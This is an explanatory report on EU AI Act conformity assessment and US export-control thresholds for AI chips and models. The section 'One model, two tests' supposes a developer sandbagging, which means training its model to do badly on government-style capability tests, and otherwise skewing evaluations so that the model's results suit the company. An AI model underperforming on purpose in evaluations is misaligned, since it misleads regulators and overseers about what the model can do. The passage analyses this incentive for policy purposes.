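# Technical tests and thresholds in EU AI conformity assessment and in export controls on advanced AI

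## How a test result becomes a legal duty

Several governments now tie a company's legal duties to measurements of its AI. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to assess certain AI systems before selling them and puts extra duties on developers of the most capable models. In the United States, export controls, which govern what goods and technology may go abroad and to whom, require a government licence for many shipments of powerful AI chips. For a time in 2026, they also required one for some AI models.

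The AI Act is largely a product safety law, related to the EU's rules on toys, lifts and medical devices. Export controls grew out of national security policy, and the officials who run them worry less about whether a product works properly than about who will have it. A single model can fall under both, and the same test result can help its developer under one law and hurt the developer under the other.

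### Four parts of a rule

A rule that turns a test result into a legal duty has four parts: what is measured, who measures it, what the threshold is, and what happens when a result crosses it. In a drink-driving law, the police measure the alcohol in a driver's breath, parliament sets the limit, and a driver over the limit loses the right to drive. Each part affects how well the rule works. Under the same limit, the police would catch far fewer drivers if drivers tested themselves and reported their own results.

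AI law often leaves one of the parts open. Article 9 of the AI Act, in the text from the Council of the European Union, covers "high-risk" systems, those whose use could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The provider (the company supplying the system) must test it before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often something may go wrong, such as one false alarm in a thousand readings. The article contains no figures. Companies that sort job applications will need different measures and limits from those that mark exams, and the main constraint on both is that they must set these before the test.

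For general-purpose models, the Act sets a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations used in training, so the provider only has to count them. The legislators left another of the Act's thresholds for others to set.

### Conformity assessment: safe enough to sell

High-risk systems go through conformity assessment, a procedure European regulators have long used for physical goods. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two of Europe's standards bodies, follows an international standard in defining it as the demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. Testing is one way to demonstrate this, alongside inspection and certification, but it is seldom enough for software. The report gives the example of medical devices. Because nobody can test software exhaustively, assessors under the EU's older device rules also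 wanted to see how the manufacturer developed its software and monitored the product after sale.

The European Commission lists exam scoring, the sorting of job applications, credit scoring, and safety components in critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. A provider in one of these areas tests its system, draws up technical documentation and goes through the assessment. It then signs a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, which makes it legally responsible for that claim, and puts the CE mark on the product, as makers of toys and kettles do. In most of the listed areas the provider carries out the assessment itself. In others it may need a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. These rules do not apply yet. After an amendment of July 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside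 regulated products such as lifts.

The Act states its requirements in general terms. For instance, a high-risk system must perform consistently for its intended purpose. Standards supply the detail engineers need. EU law defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted for repeated use and with which compliance is not compulsory. This definition appears in the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation and in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Standard*. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body has adopted at the Commission's request, to help companies apply an EU law.

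Harmonised standards are important because relying on them can give a manufacturer a legal benefit called the presumption of conformity. According to the European Ombudsman, the standards body writes the text, the Commission reviews it, and the benefit applies once the Commission has approved the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that the presumption moves the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the product has to show that it does not conform. The Ombudsman slightly overstates this effect by saying that the law automatically deems the manufacturer compliant. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. If a standard covers accuracy but not cybersecurity, the provider still has to prove the product's cybersecurity some other way.

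A provider may therefore ignore a harmonised standard, but it loses a significant advantage if it does. Of the four parts, a standard can specify what to measure and how, and perhaps how good the result has to be, which helps to set the threshold that Article 9 leaves open. The people who write standards thus have a large influence on what the law requires in practice, although no legislature has voted on their text.

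### General-purpose models: duties without a CE mark

General-purpose AI models (GPAI models) can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The large language models behind chatbots are examples. Under the AI Act, providers of GPAI models have continuing duties instead of a conformity assessment, and the models never receive a CE mark. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces these duties.

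All providers of GPAI models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also document how they trained and tested the model, though many open-source models are exempt from this. The Act adds duties for providers of models "with systemic risk", which are roughly those that are among the most capable or have a comparable impact. The text from the Council of the European Union requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

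These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office's enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, they allow the Office to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice drafted by independent experts. Following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity, which the Commission says only harmonised standards provide. The standards now in preparation cover only high-risk systems.

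Test results matter at different times for high-risk systems and GPAI models. The provider of a high-risk system must show conformity before the first sale. A GPAI model needs no certificate, and the AI Office can intervene at any point once the model is on the market. Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If a company builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model, the tool needs a conformity assessment and a CE mark, while the model's developer answers separately to the AI Office.

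### Export control: too capable to send

A government may restrict exports of a chip that works perfectly and harms nobody who uses it, to keep it from a rival's army. The AI Act barely addresses this concern, and it does not apply to systems that companies supply exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Export controls work mainly through licence requirements, which make an export unlawful unless the government has approved it. Whether an exporter needs a licence usually depends on the destination and recipient as well as the product, so a chip may need approval for one country but not for another. Officials may grant a licence application, refuse it or attach conditions, so crossing a technical limit does not by itself ban an export.

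The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, defines "export" broadly. Its *§ 734.13 Export* covers sending an item out of the United States in any manner, including electronically. It also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a "deemed export". Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a conversation or a look at a piece of equipment is enough if the foreign person learns the technology from it. There are exceptions, but an AI company in California can export controlled source code by releasing it to a foreign person in its own office.

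### Proxies and capabilities

A regulator can use two kinds of threshold to single out the most capable AI. A proxy threshold is a limit on something easy to measure that stands in for capability, such as the speed of a chip or the computation used to train a model. A capability threshold is a limit on what the model does in tests. Those tests are often benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare models.

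Proxies have an advantage in timing, because a company knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before the run begins. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the limit or learning that it will, which may be long before there is a finished model to test. But a proxy can become a less accurate measure of what it stands for. When developers learn to get more out of the same amount of computation, a dangerous model can stay under the limit, and a harmless one may exceed it.

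The AI Act uses computing as a proxy, presuming that a model above the limit has "high-impact capabilities". The provider may then argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof here, whereas the authorities bear it under the presumption of conformity. The Act also provides for evaluating capabilities directly, with benchmarks and other tools. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 led to a classified capability threshold based directly on what models can do in cyberattacks.

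Capability thresholds avoid the drift but create a new problem, because a model has no single score. Its result depends on how the testers word the tasks, whether the model may run code or search the web, how many attempts it gets and how much computing time they allow. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. Two competent teams can report very different results for the same model because one put more effort into elicitation.

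### One model, two tests

This affects a company's incentives. Suppose a developer has built a model that is very good at finding faults in software. It sells the model in Europe as a safety component for waterworks, where the model checks the control software and stops a pump if it finds a fault that could endanger people. Before the sale, the company decides that the model must find at least 90 of 100 known faults to pass. The model finds 94, and the company records a pass.

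In the United States, officials want to know whether the same model could help an attacker, since faults can be exploited as well as repaired. They give it 100 programs with hidden weaknesses. Under the rule in this invented case, a model that breaks into 50 or more needs an export licence. The model breaks into 35 with one attempt at each program and no tools, but 70 with 20 attempts, the ability to run code, and prompts from an engineer who knows it well.

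Both tests measure nearly the same skill, but the company wants a high score in the European test and a low one in the American test. In the European test, it has an incentive to choose easy faults, or faults that resemble the ones in the training data, and to give the model more computing time than a real waterworks would. In the American test, it benefits from withholding its best prompts. It could also train the model to do badly on tasks that look like the government's, a practice known as sandbagging. A regulator who borrows a testing method from the other field therefore has to reconsider who runs the test and who chooses the settings.

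In both the capability test and the safety test, a tester who makes little effort is also likely to produce the result the company hopes for. If the model breaks into 70 programs, that proves it can do so, but a score of 35 shows only that it did not do better under those conditions. Likewise, a serious failure in a safety test proves that the product has a defect, while a clean record may mean only that nobody looked very hard.

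Companies have reasons to resist these temptations. A developer that wants customers will advertise how capable its model is, so it cannot easily publish a record score while reporting a poor one to the government. A waterworks that buys a bad fault detector will find out, and may sue. These pressures are weaker where the tests are secret, or where the dangerous skill is one that customers don't pay for, such as helping to make a weapon.

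The EU's rules for GPAI models contain both safety tests and capability tests, so the two kinds of test do not divide neatly between the EU and the US. A provider whose model is near the threshold for systemic risk has a reason to make it look less capable, because a model below the threshold avoids the extra duties. A provider whose model is above the threshold must search it for dangers and reduce the ones it finds, so a thorough search creates more work for the provider, which also pays for the search.

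## Performance limits on exported computers and chips, from the 1990s to November 2026

The United States limited computer exports by speed long before AI chips existed, because fast computers can help a country develop nuclear weapons. From 1991, American exporters had to calculate each machine's Composite Theoretical Performance, a speed rating in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They needed a licence if the rating was too high for the destination country. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, pointed out in its 1998 report *Export Controls* that the rating measured a machine's raw speed, not how well it would run a given application.

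### The MTOPS years

From 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, while Iran, Iraq and Libya could buy practically no high-performance computers. Most of the argument was over the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. In January 1996 the limit for these countries was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. It rose to 28,000 for both in August 2000, to 85,000 in January 2001 and to 190,000 a year later. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reported seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase.

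The usual reason for raising the limit was that computers were improving very fast. A 1997 law also required the president to explain each increase to Congress, covering whether other countries sold such machines, what military uses they had and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found these explanations weak, and told a U.S. Senate committee that the president had not adequately justified the January 2001 increase. The next increase had even weaker support. The government's report predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. When GAO contacted the companies, only Unisys was making one. The prediction had come from the computer industry, and an industry coalition had asked for the higher limit.

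A more basic problem was that buyers could link many slow computers into a fast one. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective for this reason. People had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. One of the clusters GAO pictured was at a research centre in India, a third-tier country. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

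Officials disagreed about how much this mattered. Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software people had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match stand-alone machines. The State Department thought clustering had made effective control impossible. If the Defense Department was right, the limit was still keeping useful machines from China, and raising it to 190,000 gave up that advantage.

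### Adjusted Peak Performance

In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, 40 states that coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses, agreed to replace MTOPS. The United States adopted the new measure in April 2006, and BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains the change. Computers process numbers of different lengths, measured in bits. Short numbers are quicker to process but less precise, and the military's scientific calculations need long ones. MTOPS counted work on short numbers, which cheap PC processors were by then doing in bulk for sound and video, so it overstated these processors' scientific power by up to a factor of two.

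The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. For each processor, the exporter takes the highest possible rate of these operations, in trillions a second, and multiplies it by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The sum of these weighted rates is the machine's APP in Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT). BIS chose the weights as rough estimates of the share of peak speed that each type of processor reaches on real applications. The new limit for countries such as China was 0.75 WT.

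BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives several examples. A 2.6 GHz AMD Opteron processor performs two operations per cycle, or 0.0052 trillion a second, which gives 0.00156 WT after weighting. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 of these processors scores 1.6 WT, more than twice the limit. An ordinary server with four of them scores 0.00624 WT, and linking more such servers by Ethernet does not raise the score, because exporters had to add up machines only if they were connected by special high-speed networks.

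The new formula did not solve the clustering problem. BIS accepted that China already had powerful clusters, some of them among the world's 500 fastest computers. It therefore set the limit with a narrower and more realistic aim, which was to catch specialised machines that were harder to copy.

Wassenaar's members have since raised the limit several times. The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, takes most of its control list from Wassenaar and similar groups, so its entry for computers also uses APP. APP is a poor filter for AI because AI chips do most of their arithmetic on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which APP does not count. Neural networks tolerate this lower precision. A chip that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, and under the EU entry an AI server needs a licence only if its 64-bit speed is high enough.

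### Total processing performance and the redesigned chips

The United States then acted on its own. On 7 October 2022 BIS released controls on advanced computing chips, which it revised a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The measure of speed in these rules, now called total processing performance (TPP), brings back the short numbers that BIS had removed in 2006. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula in words, which amounts to:

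TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The formula counts each as two operations, as chip makers do in their data sheets, so a chip's TPP is its advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% above the limit of 4,800. Its successor, the H100, performs about 989.5 trillion, for a TPP of 15,832. The H100 can perform twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP stays the same because the bit length is halved.

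Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips, so a slow connection makes a chip less useful. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its connection cut to 400 GB/s and its processing speed unchanged. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. Chinese companies could then buy a chip with more than three times the TPP limit without a licence, because its connection speed was below 600 GB/s.

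BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by replacing the connection speed criterion with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). The strictest control then applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

The density limit makes it harder to avoid the TPP limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If a company divided the design of an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the limit of 4,800, and a buyer could wire them together again. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19, and all four would need a licence.

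The A800 and H800 failed the new test, and Nvidia designed the H20. Its TPP is about 2,370 and its silicon is as large as the H100's, which gives a density of about 2.9. The rule also had a second, lower tier of limits, which began at a TPP of 2,400 for a chip of that density, so the H20 was just under it.

The H20 was much slower at calculation than an H100 but moved data to and from its memory faster, which helps in running large models. TPP and density do not measure memory speed. In December 2024 BIS placed controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, the hardware controls had until then concentrated on the processors. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to send the H20 to China, citing the chip's memory and connection speeds. A few months later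 the government began allowing sales again.

### Licences for H200-class chips

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send chips above the limits to China under a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, and the MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, which is 0.4% below the new TPP limit. Exporters still need a licence, and applications for faster chips still face a presumption of denial.

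Exporters must meet many conditions. For any given chip, the total TPP an exporter ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders and that the chips are not for military use. It must also describe how the buyer will keep the chips physically secure and screen anyone who uses them remotely.

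The rule also requires an independent laboratory to test the chips before export. The exporter chooses and pays the lab, which must have its headquarters in the United States. No company from China or another country under a US arms embargo may control the lab, and it may have no financial interest in the deal apart from its fee. The lab checks that the chip's TPP, total memory bandwidth, connection speed, and the capacity of the memory packaged with it are no higher than the exporter stated in the licence application. Every shipment needs a certificate, but the lab may test a sample it picks from a batch. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason.

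This is a large change from 2006, when a manufacturer's brochure was enough. The testing requirement may be meant to raise revenue as well as improve measurement. The tests must take place in the United States, and *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that this forces the chips through American customs. The White House had put a 25% tariff on imports of such chips the day before the rule took effect, so the government collects a share of each sale to China.

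IAPS is more worried about quantity. It estimates that the cap of half of US sales would let China import up to 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, about two years of China's own chip production. It also doubts the promises about security and remote users, because BIS has little means of checking them or punishing a buyer once the chips are in China. The laboratory can confirm the type of chip, but most of the remaining risk depends on who uses it and for what.

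### Renting chips abroad

A company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries bought American chips and sold computing time on them to Chinese customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

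Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in a group. BIS did not express the limit in chips, but National Law Review calculated that 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, would exceed it. That is 95 servers with eight chips each. For Nvidia's newer B300, at about 54,000 TPP, the number is 223 chips.

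The limit applies to the computing power that goes to restricted companies. A centre with 10,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to a Chinese company stays below it. Lawyers differ in how they describe the count when a centre has several restricted customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the amount that goes to "a" restricted company. The wording that National Law Review quotes uses "companies", which suggests that the centre must add up the computing power it rents to all of them. On that reading, ten Chinese companies renting 100 H100s each would put the centre over the limit.

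The rule also adds together the processing performance of linked data centres. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites joined by a network, physically or digitally, to work as a single pool. According to Katten, signs that sites are linked include sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data between them. If three linked sites each rent 300 H100s to Chinese companies, each provides about 4.7 million TPP, but together they provide 14.2 million and cross the limit. Under the 2006 formula, an Ethernet cluster counted as one server, so the rule belatedly addresses GAO's complaint about clustering.

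Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. The duty continues after delivery. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already in place can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to restricted companies. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt.

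The same rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, along with its control on the weights of AI models, which BIS had declined to enforce. The Diffusion Rule had allowed a customer 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. That is more than twice the new figure, but the two are hard to compare because the older limit applied to shipments of chips and the new one to their use.

### Are hardware limits good proxies?

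Hardware limits have practical advantages. They are public, so a chip maker knows before starting a design whether the product will need a licence, and a buyer can check from a data sheet. BIS wanted a measure that gave one number for each computer, was easy to calculate, did not depend on software and could be audited by the government. MTOPS had lost some of these qualities by the end of its use. Exporters sometimes needed confidential design details to calculate it, and even experts disagreed about the right value.

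Peak speed also does not depend on who runs the machine or how much effort they put into testing it. According to BIS's guide, better software can double a computer's actual performance on some applications.

That holds only if the data sheet is accurate. The laboratories of January 2026 have to confirm that a chip is no faster than the exporter stated, but a speed test shows only how fast it ran during the test. The chip may have spare capacity that its maker has switched off. BIS faced this problem in 2006 with computers whose owners could pay the manufacturer to make them faster. It told exporters to rate the machine as shipped and to recalculate after any upgrade. That is sensible for an honest seller, but to catch a dishonest one, a lab would have to understand the chip's design as well as measure its speed.

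The most common objection to hardware limits is that companies design products to fit just under them. One reply is that limits are supposed to work this way. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, so a Chinese company that buys it instead gets much less computing power. This reply is weak for the A800, whose processing speed was not reduced.

 The difference is that the H20 gave up the property the limit was meant to control, and the A800 gave up a secondary one.

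BIS has responded to redesigns by measuring more properties, first density and then memory bandwidth. In 2023 it also created what Mondaq calls a "gray zone", in which exporters must notify the government before they ship certain chips below the main limits. The January 2026 rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this excludes models designed only for export. This restriction is probably the best of BIS's responses to redesigns, because a company cannot redesign a chip that is already on the market. However, the government will have to update the rule whenever it wants to admit a newer chip.

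Limits also become outdated. Governments can revise them, but officials raised the MTOPS limit repeatedly on thin evidence, some of it from companies that stood to gain. BIS has mostly kept its main limit for AI chips unchanged. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) still gives it as a TPP of 4,800, the figure from 2022, although a B300 now has more than 11 times that. Keeping the limit unchanged makes sense if the aim is to hold China at a fixed level while everyone else moves ahead, but less sense once Chinese companies can make enough of their own chips above the limit. Congress told presidents to study this question of foreign availability in the 1990s.

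The limit on rented computing, 12,000,000 TPP, is equivalent to about 758 H100s. Running without a break at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, these chips would take a little over a year to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Technical progress may create reasons both to raise the limit and to lower it. More ordinary customers will rent that much computing as chips get faster, and suppliers will ask BIS to raise the limit. But as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, the same TPP will produce more dangerous models, which is a reason to lower it.

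## Who assesses high-risk AI systems under the AI Act

An AI system is high-risk under the AI Act because of the purpose its provider sells it for, whereas a chip needs an export licence because of its speed. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk and one that corrects spelling is not, even if both use the same language model. How well the first tool ranks applicants does not affect its classification.

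The Act calls this the system's "intended purpose". The definition, which appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A company that advertises a tool to recruiters therefore gains little by writing "not for recruitment" in the manual. A customer that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original developer must then supply documentation and technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

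### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 of the Act covers listed uses and regulated products. The listed uses are in Annex III and fall into eight areas. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* gives these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The regulated products are those covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system in this second group is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third party to assess the product.

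The Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 amendment, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude functions that only add convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) cites an example from the Commission's draft guidance, software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. That software is a safety component, however the provider describes it, because a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

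The listed uses have exemptions for narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, detection of patterns in past decisions, and preparatory tasks, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. No exemption applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates them by automated processing of their personal data. A program that converts CVs into a common format might be exempt, but one that scores applicants is not. The provider itself decides whether its system is exempt. It must write down its reasons before the sale and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the reasons.

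The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, more than three months late. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), a high-risk system remains high-risk under the draft even if a person makes the final decision. Several AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose also count as one system, so a provider cannot avoid the classification by splitting its product into parts that seem harmless. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably follow them. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

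### Who carries out the assessment

The table shows who assesses each group of systems after the July 2026 amendment.

| System | Assessor |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment, exams and credit | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
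| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body |
| AI in machinery | Whoever the machinery law names |

Most providers of listed systems assess compliance themselves, with no outsider taking part, through the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI of the Act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks that its quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, meets the Act's requirements. The provider then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies, and checks that it developed the system as the documentation describes.

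Biometric systems are the exception among the listed uses. They include remote identification systems, which identify people using a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, and systems that sort people by their physical features or infer their emotions. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider may use internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which are technical rules the Commission can adopt itself. It needs a notified body if neither exists, if it has applied only part of a standard, or if the Commission has published the standard with a restriction. In that last case, the body assesses only the restricted part. If neither standards nor common specifications are ready when the rules start to apply, every provider of a biometric system will need a notified body.

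When a system for police, immigration or asylum authorities has to go through the notified-body procedure, the public authority that supervises such systems acts as the notified body instead of a private firm.

For regulated products, the provider goes through the assessment that the product law already requires, and the assessor also checks the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. A manufacturer that adds AI keeps this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Under the draft guidelines, a self-assessed product can still be high-risk, though Mondaq reports that some companies had hoped to argue otherwise.

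Machinery was in the same group until July 2026, when the Omnibus removed it, so most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers of industrial robots will then have one law to follow, which is supposed to provide the same level of protection.

### The provider sets the pass mark

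The provider must test the system against limits it has set in advance, and may do so under real-world conditions as well as in the laboratory. The European Commission's *Article 9* also requires the provider to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". The wording does not specify who judges, but under internal control it can only be the provider.

Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A robust system keeps working despite errors or unusual inputs. Recital 74 calls for an "appropriate" level of each, given the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and for providers to declare the expected performance in the instructions for use. A buyer can use these declarations to compare two products if their providers used the same measure.

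There is no common measure yet. Article 15(2) provides for benchmarks and measurement methods, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) aims to inform both that work and the standards. A product that meets the relevant requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

The provider therefore chooses the measure, the limit and the test data, and then decides whether the system has passed. The limit has to suit the system's purpose, and an authority that later inspects the file may conclude that it does not. But the Act contains no figure that the authority could cite when objecting to a limit of, say, 85%.

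### What a notified body can demand

The notified-body procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII* also starts with the provider's documents. The provider chooses a body and declares that it has not made the same application to another, which makes it harder to try several bodies. The body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where relevant, the provider must give it full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary.

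If the documents do not show whether the system conforms, the body may ask for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must run suitable tests itself. It may request access to the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers that training has adjusted), only after it has tried every other reasonable way of checking conformity, and it must give reasons for the request.

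This order protects trade secrets, but it could make some faults hard to find. A face-recognition system might perform well on every test set the body can assemble and still have a hidden weakness that only examining the model would reveal. The body could not ask to see the model until it had established that its other methods were insufficient, and good test results would give it little reason to doubt them.

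If a system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. If it fails, the body must explain why in detail, and if the training data is at fault, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the body carries out periodic audits and may run more tests during them. Notified bodies that assess AI in products such as medical devices have the same powers over data, tests and models.

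### A CV screener and a face-recognition system

A company might, for example, sell software for ranking job applicants. Recruitment is a listed use, and no exemption applies because the software profiles people. The company tests the software on 2,000 old applications, of which recruiters shortlisted 400. Before the test, it decides that the software must place at least 90% of those 400 in the top third of its ranking, and that the shares of men and women who reach the top third may differ by no more than five percentage points.

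The software places 372 of the 400 (93%) in the top third, and the gap between men and women is four points. The company records a pass, completes its documentation and checks it under internal control. It then signs the declaration of conformity, registers the software in the EU database and applies the CE mark.

Nobody outside the company has looked at the results. A competitor could have set its limits at 75% and ten points and received the same mark. The choice of measure may matter even more than the limits. This test measures agreement with past recruiters, so if they overlooked good candidates, the software can pass by overlooking them too.

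A second company sells a camera system that looks for banned spectators at the entrance to a stadium. (Data protection law may separately restrict its use.) The company allows one false alarm per 10,000 visitors. With a crowd of 40,000, stewards would wrongly stop about four people at each match. At one false alarm per 1,000 visitors, they would wrongly stop about 40.

If this company has fully applied harmonised standards, it can assess the system itself, as the CV company did. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. Suppose the body sees that the test data contain few people over 60 and asks for a further test. The false alarm rate for this group is one in 500, because the training data contain too few older faces. The body refuses the certificate, and the company has to collect better data, retrain the system and apply again before it can use the CE mark. The CV company might have had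 a similar problem with older applicants, but it would have found the problem only if it had thought to test for it.

### Changes after the sale

A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If the CV company starts selling its software for choosing whom to dismiss, it has changed the purpose and must assess the software again.

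Changes in the performance of a system that keeps learning after it is sold do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Without this rule, a system that learned from each day's work might need a new assessment every day. But the rule also gives providers a reason to describe the expected changes as broadly as they can.

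The assessment route determines who decides whether a change is substantial. A provider with a certificate must tell its notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider assesses its own system and also decides whether a change is substantial. This question will come up often for products built on language models, because developers replace their models every few months and a new version can produce different results for the same CVs.

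### Later dates and too few assessors

The main effect of the Omnibus was to postpone the rules for listed uses by sixteen months, to December 2027, and those for products by a year, to August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and conformity assessment frameworks.

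For some products the delay will last much longer. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and selling one unit before then exempts all later units of the same type and model. A company that sells its first CV screener in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Such exemptions are standard in product law and spare companies from certifying old stock, but software has no stock to run out, so a company can keep selling an exempt version for years.

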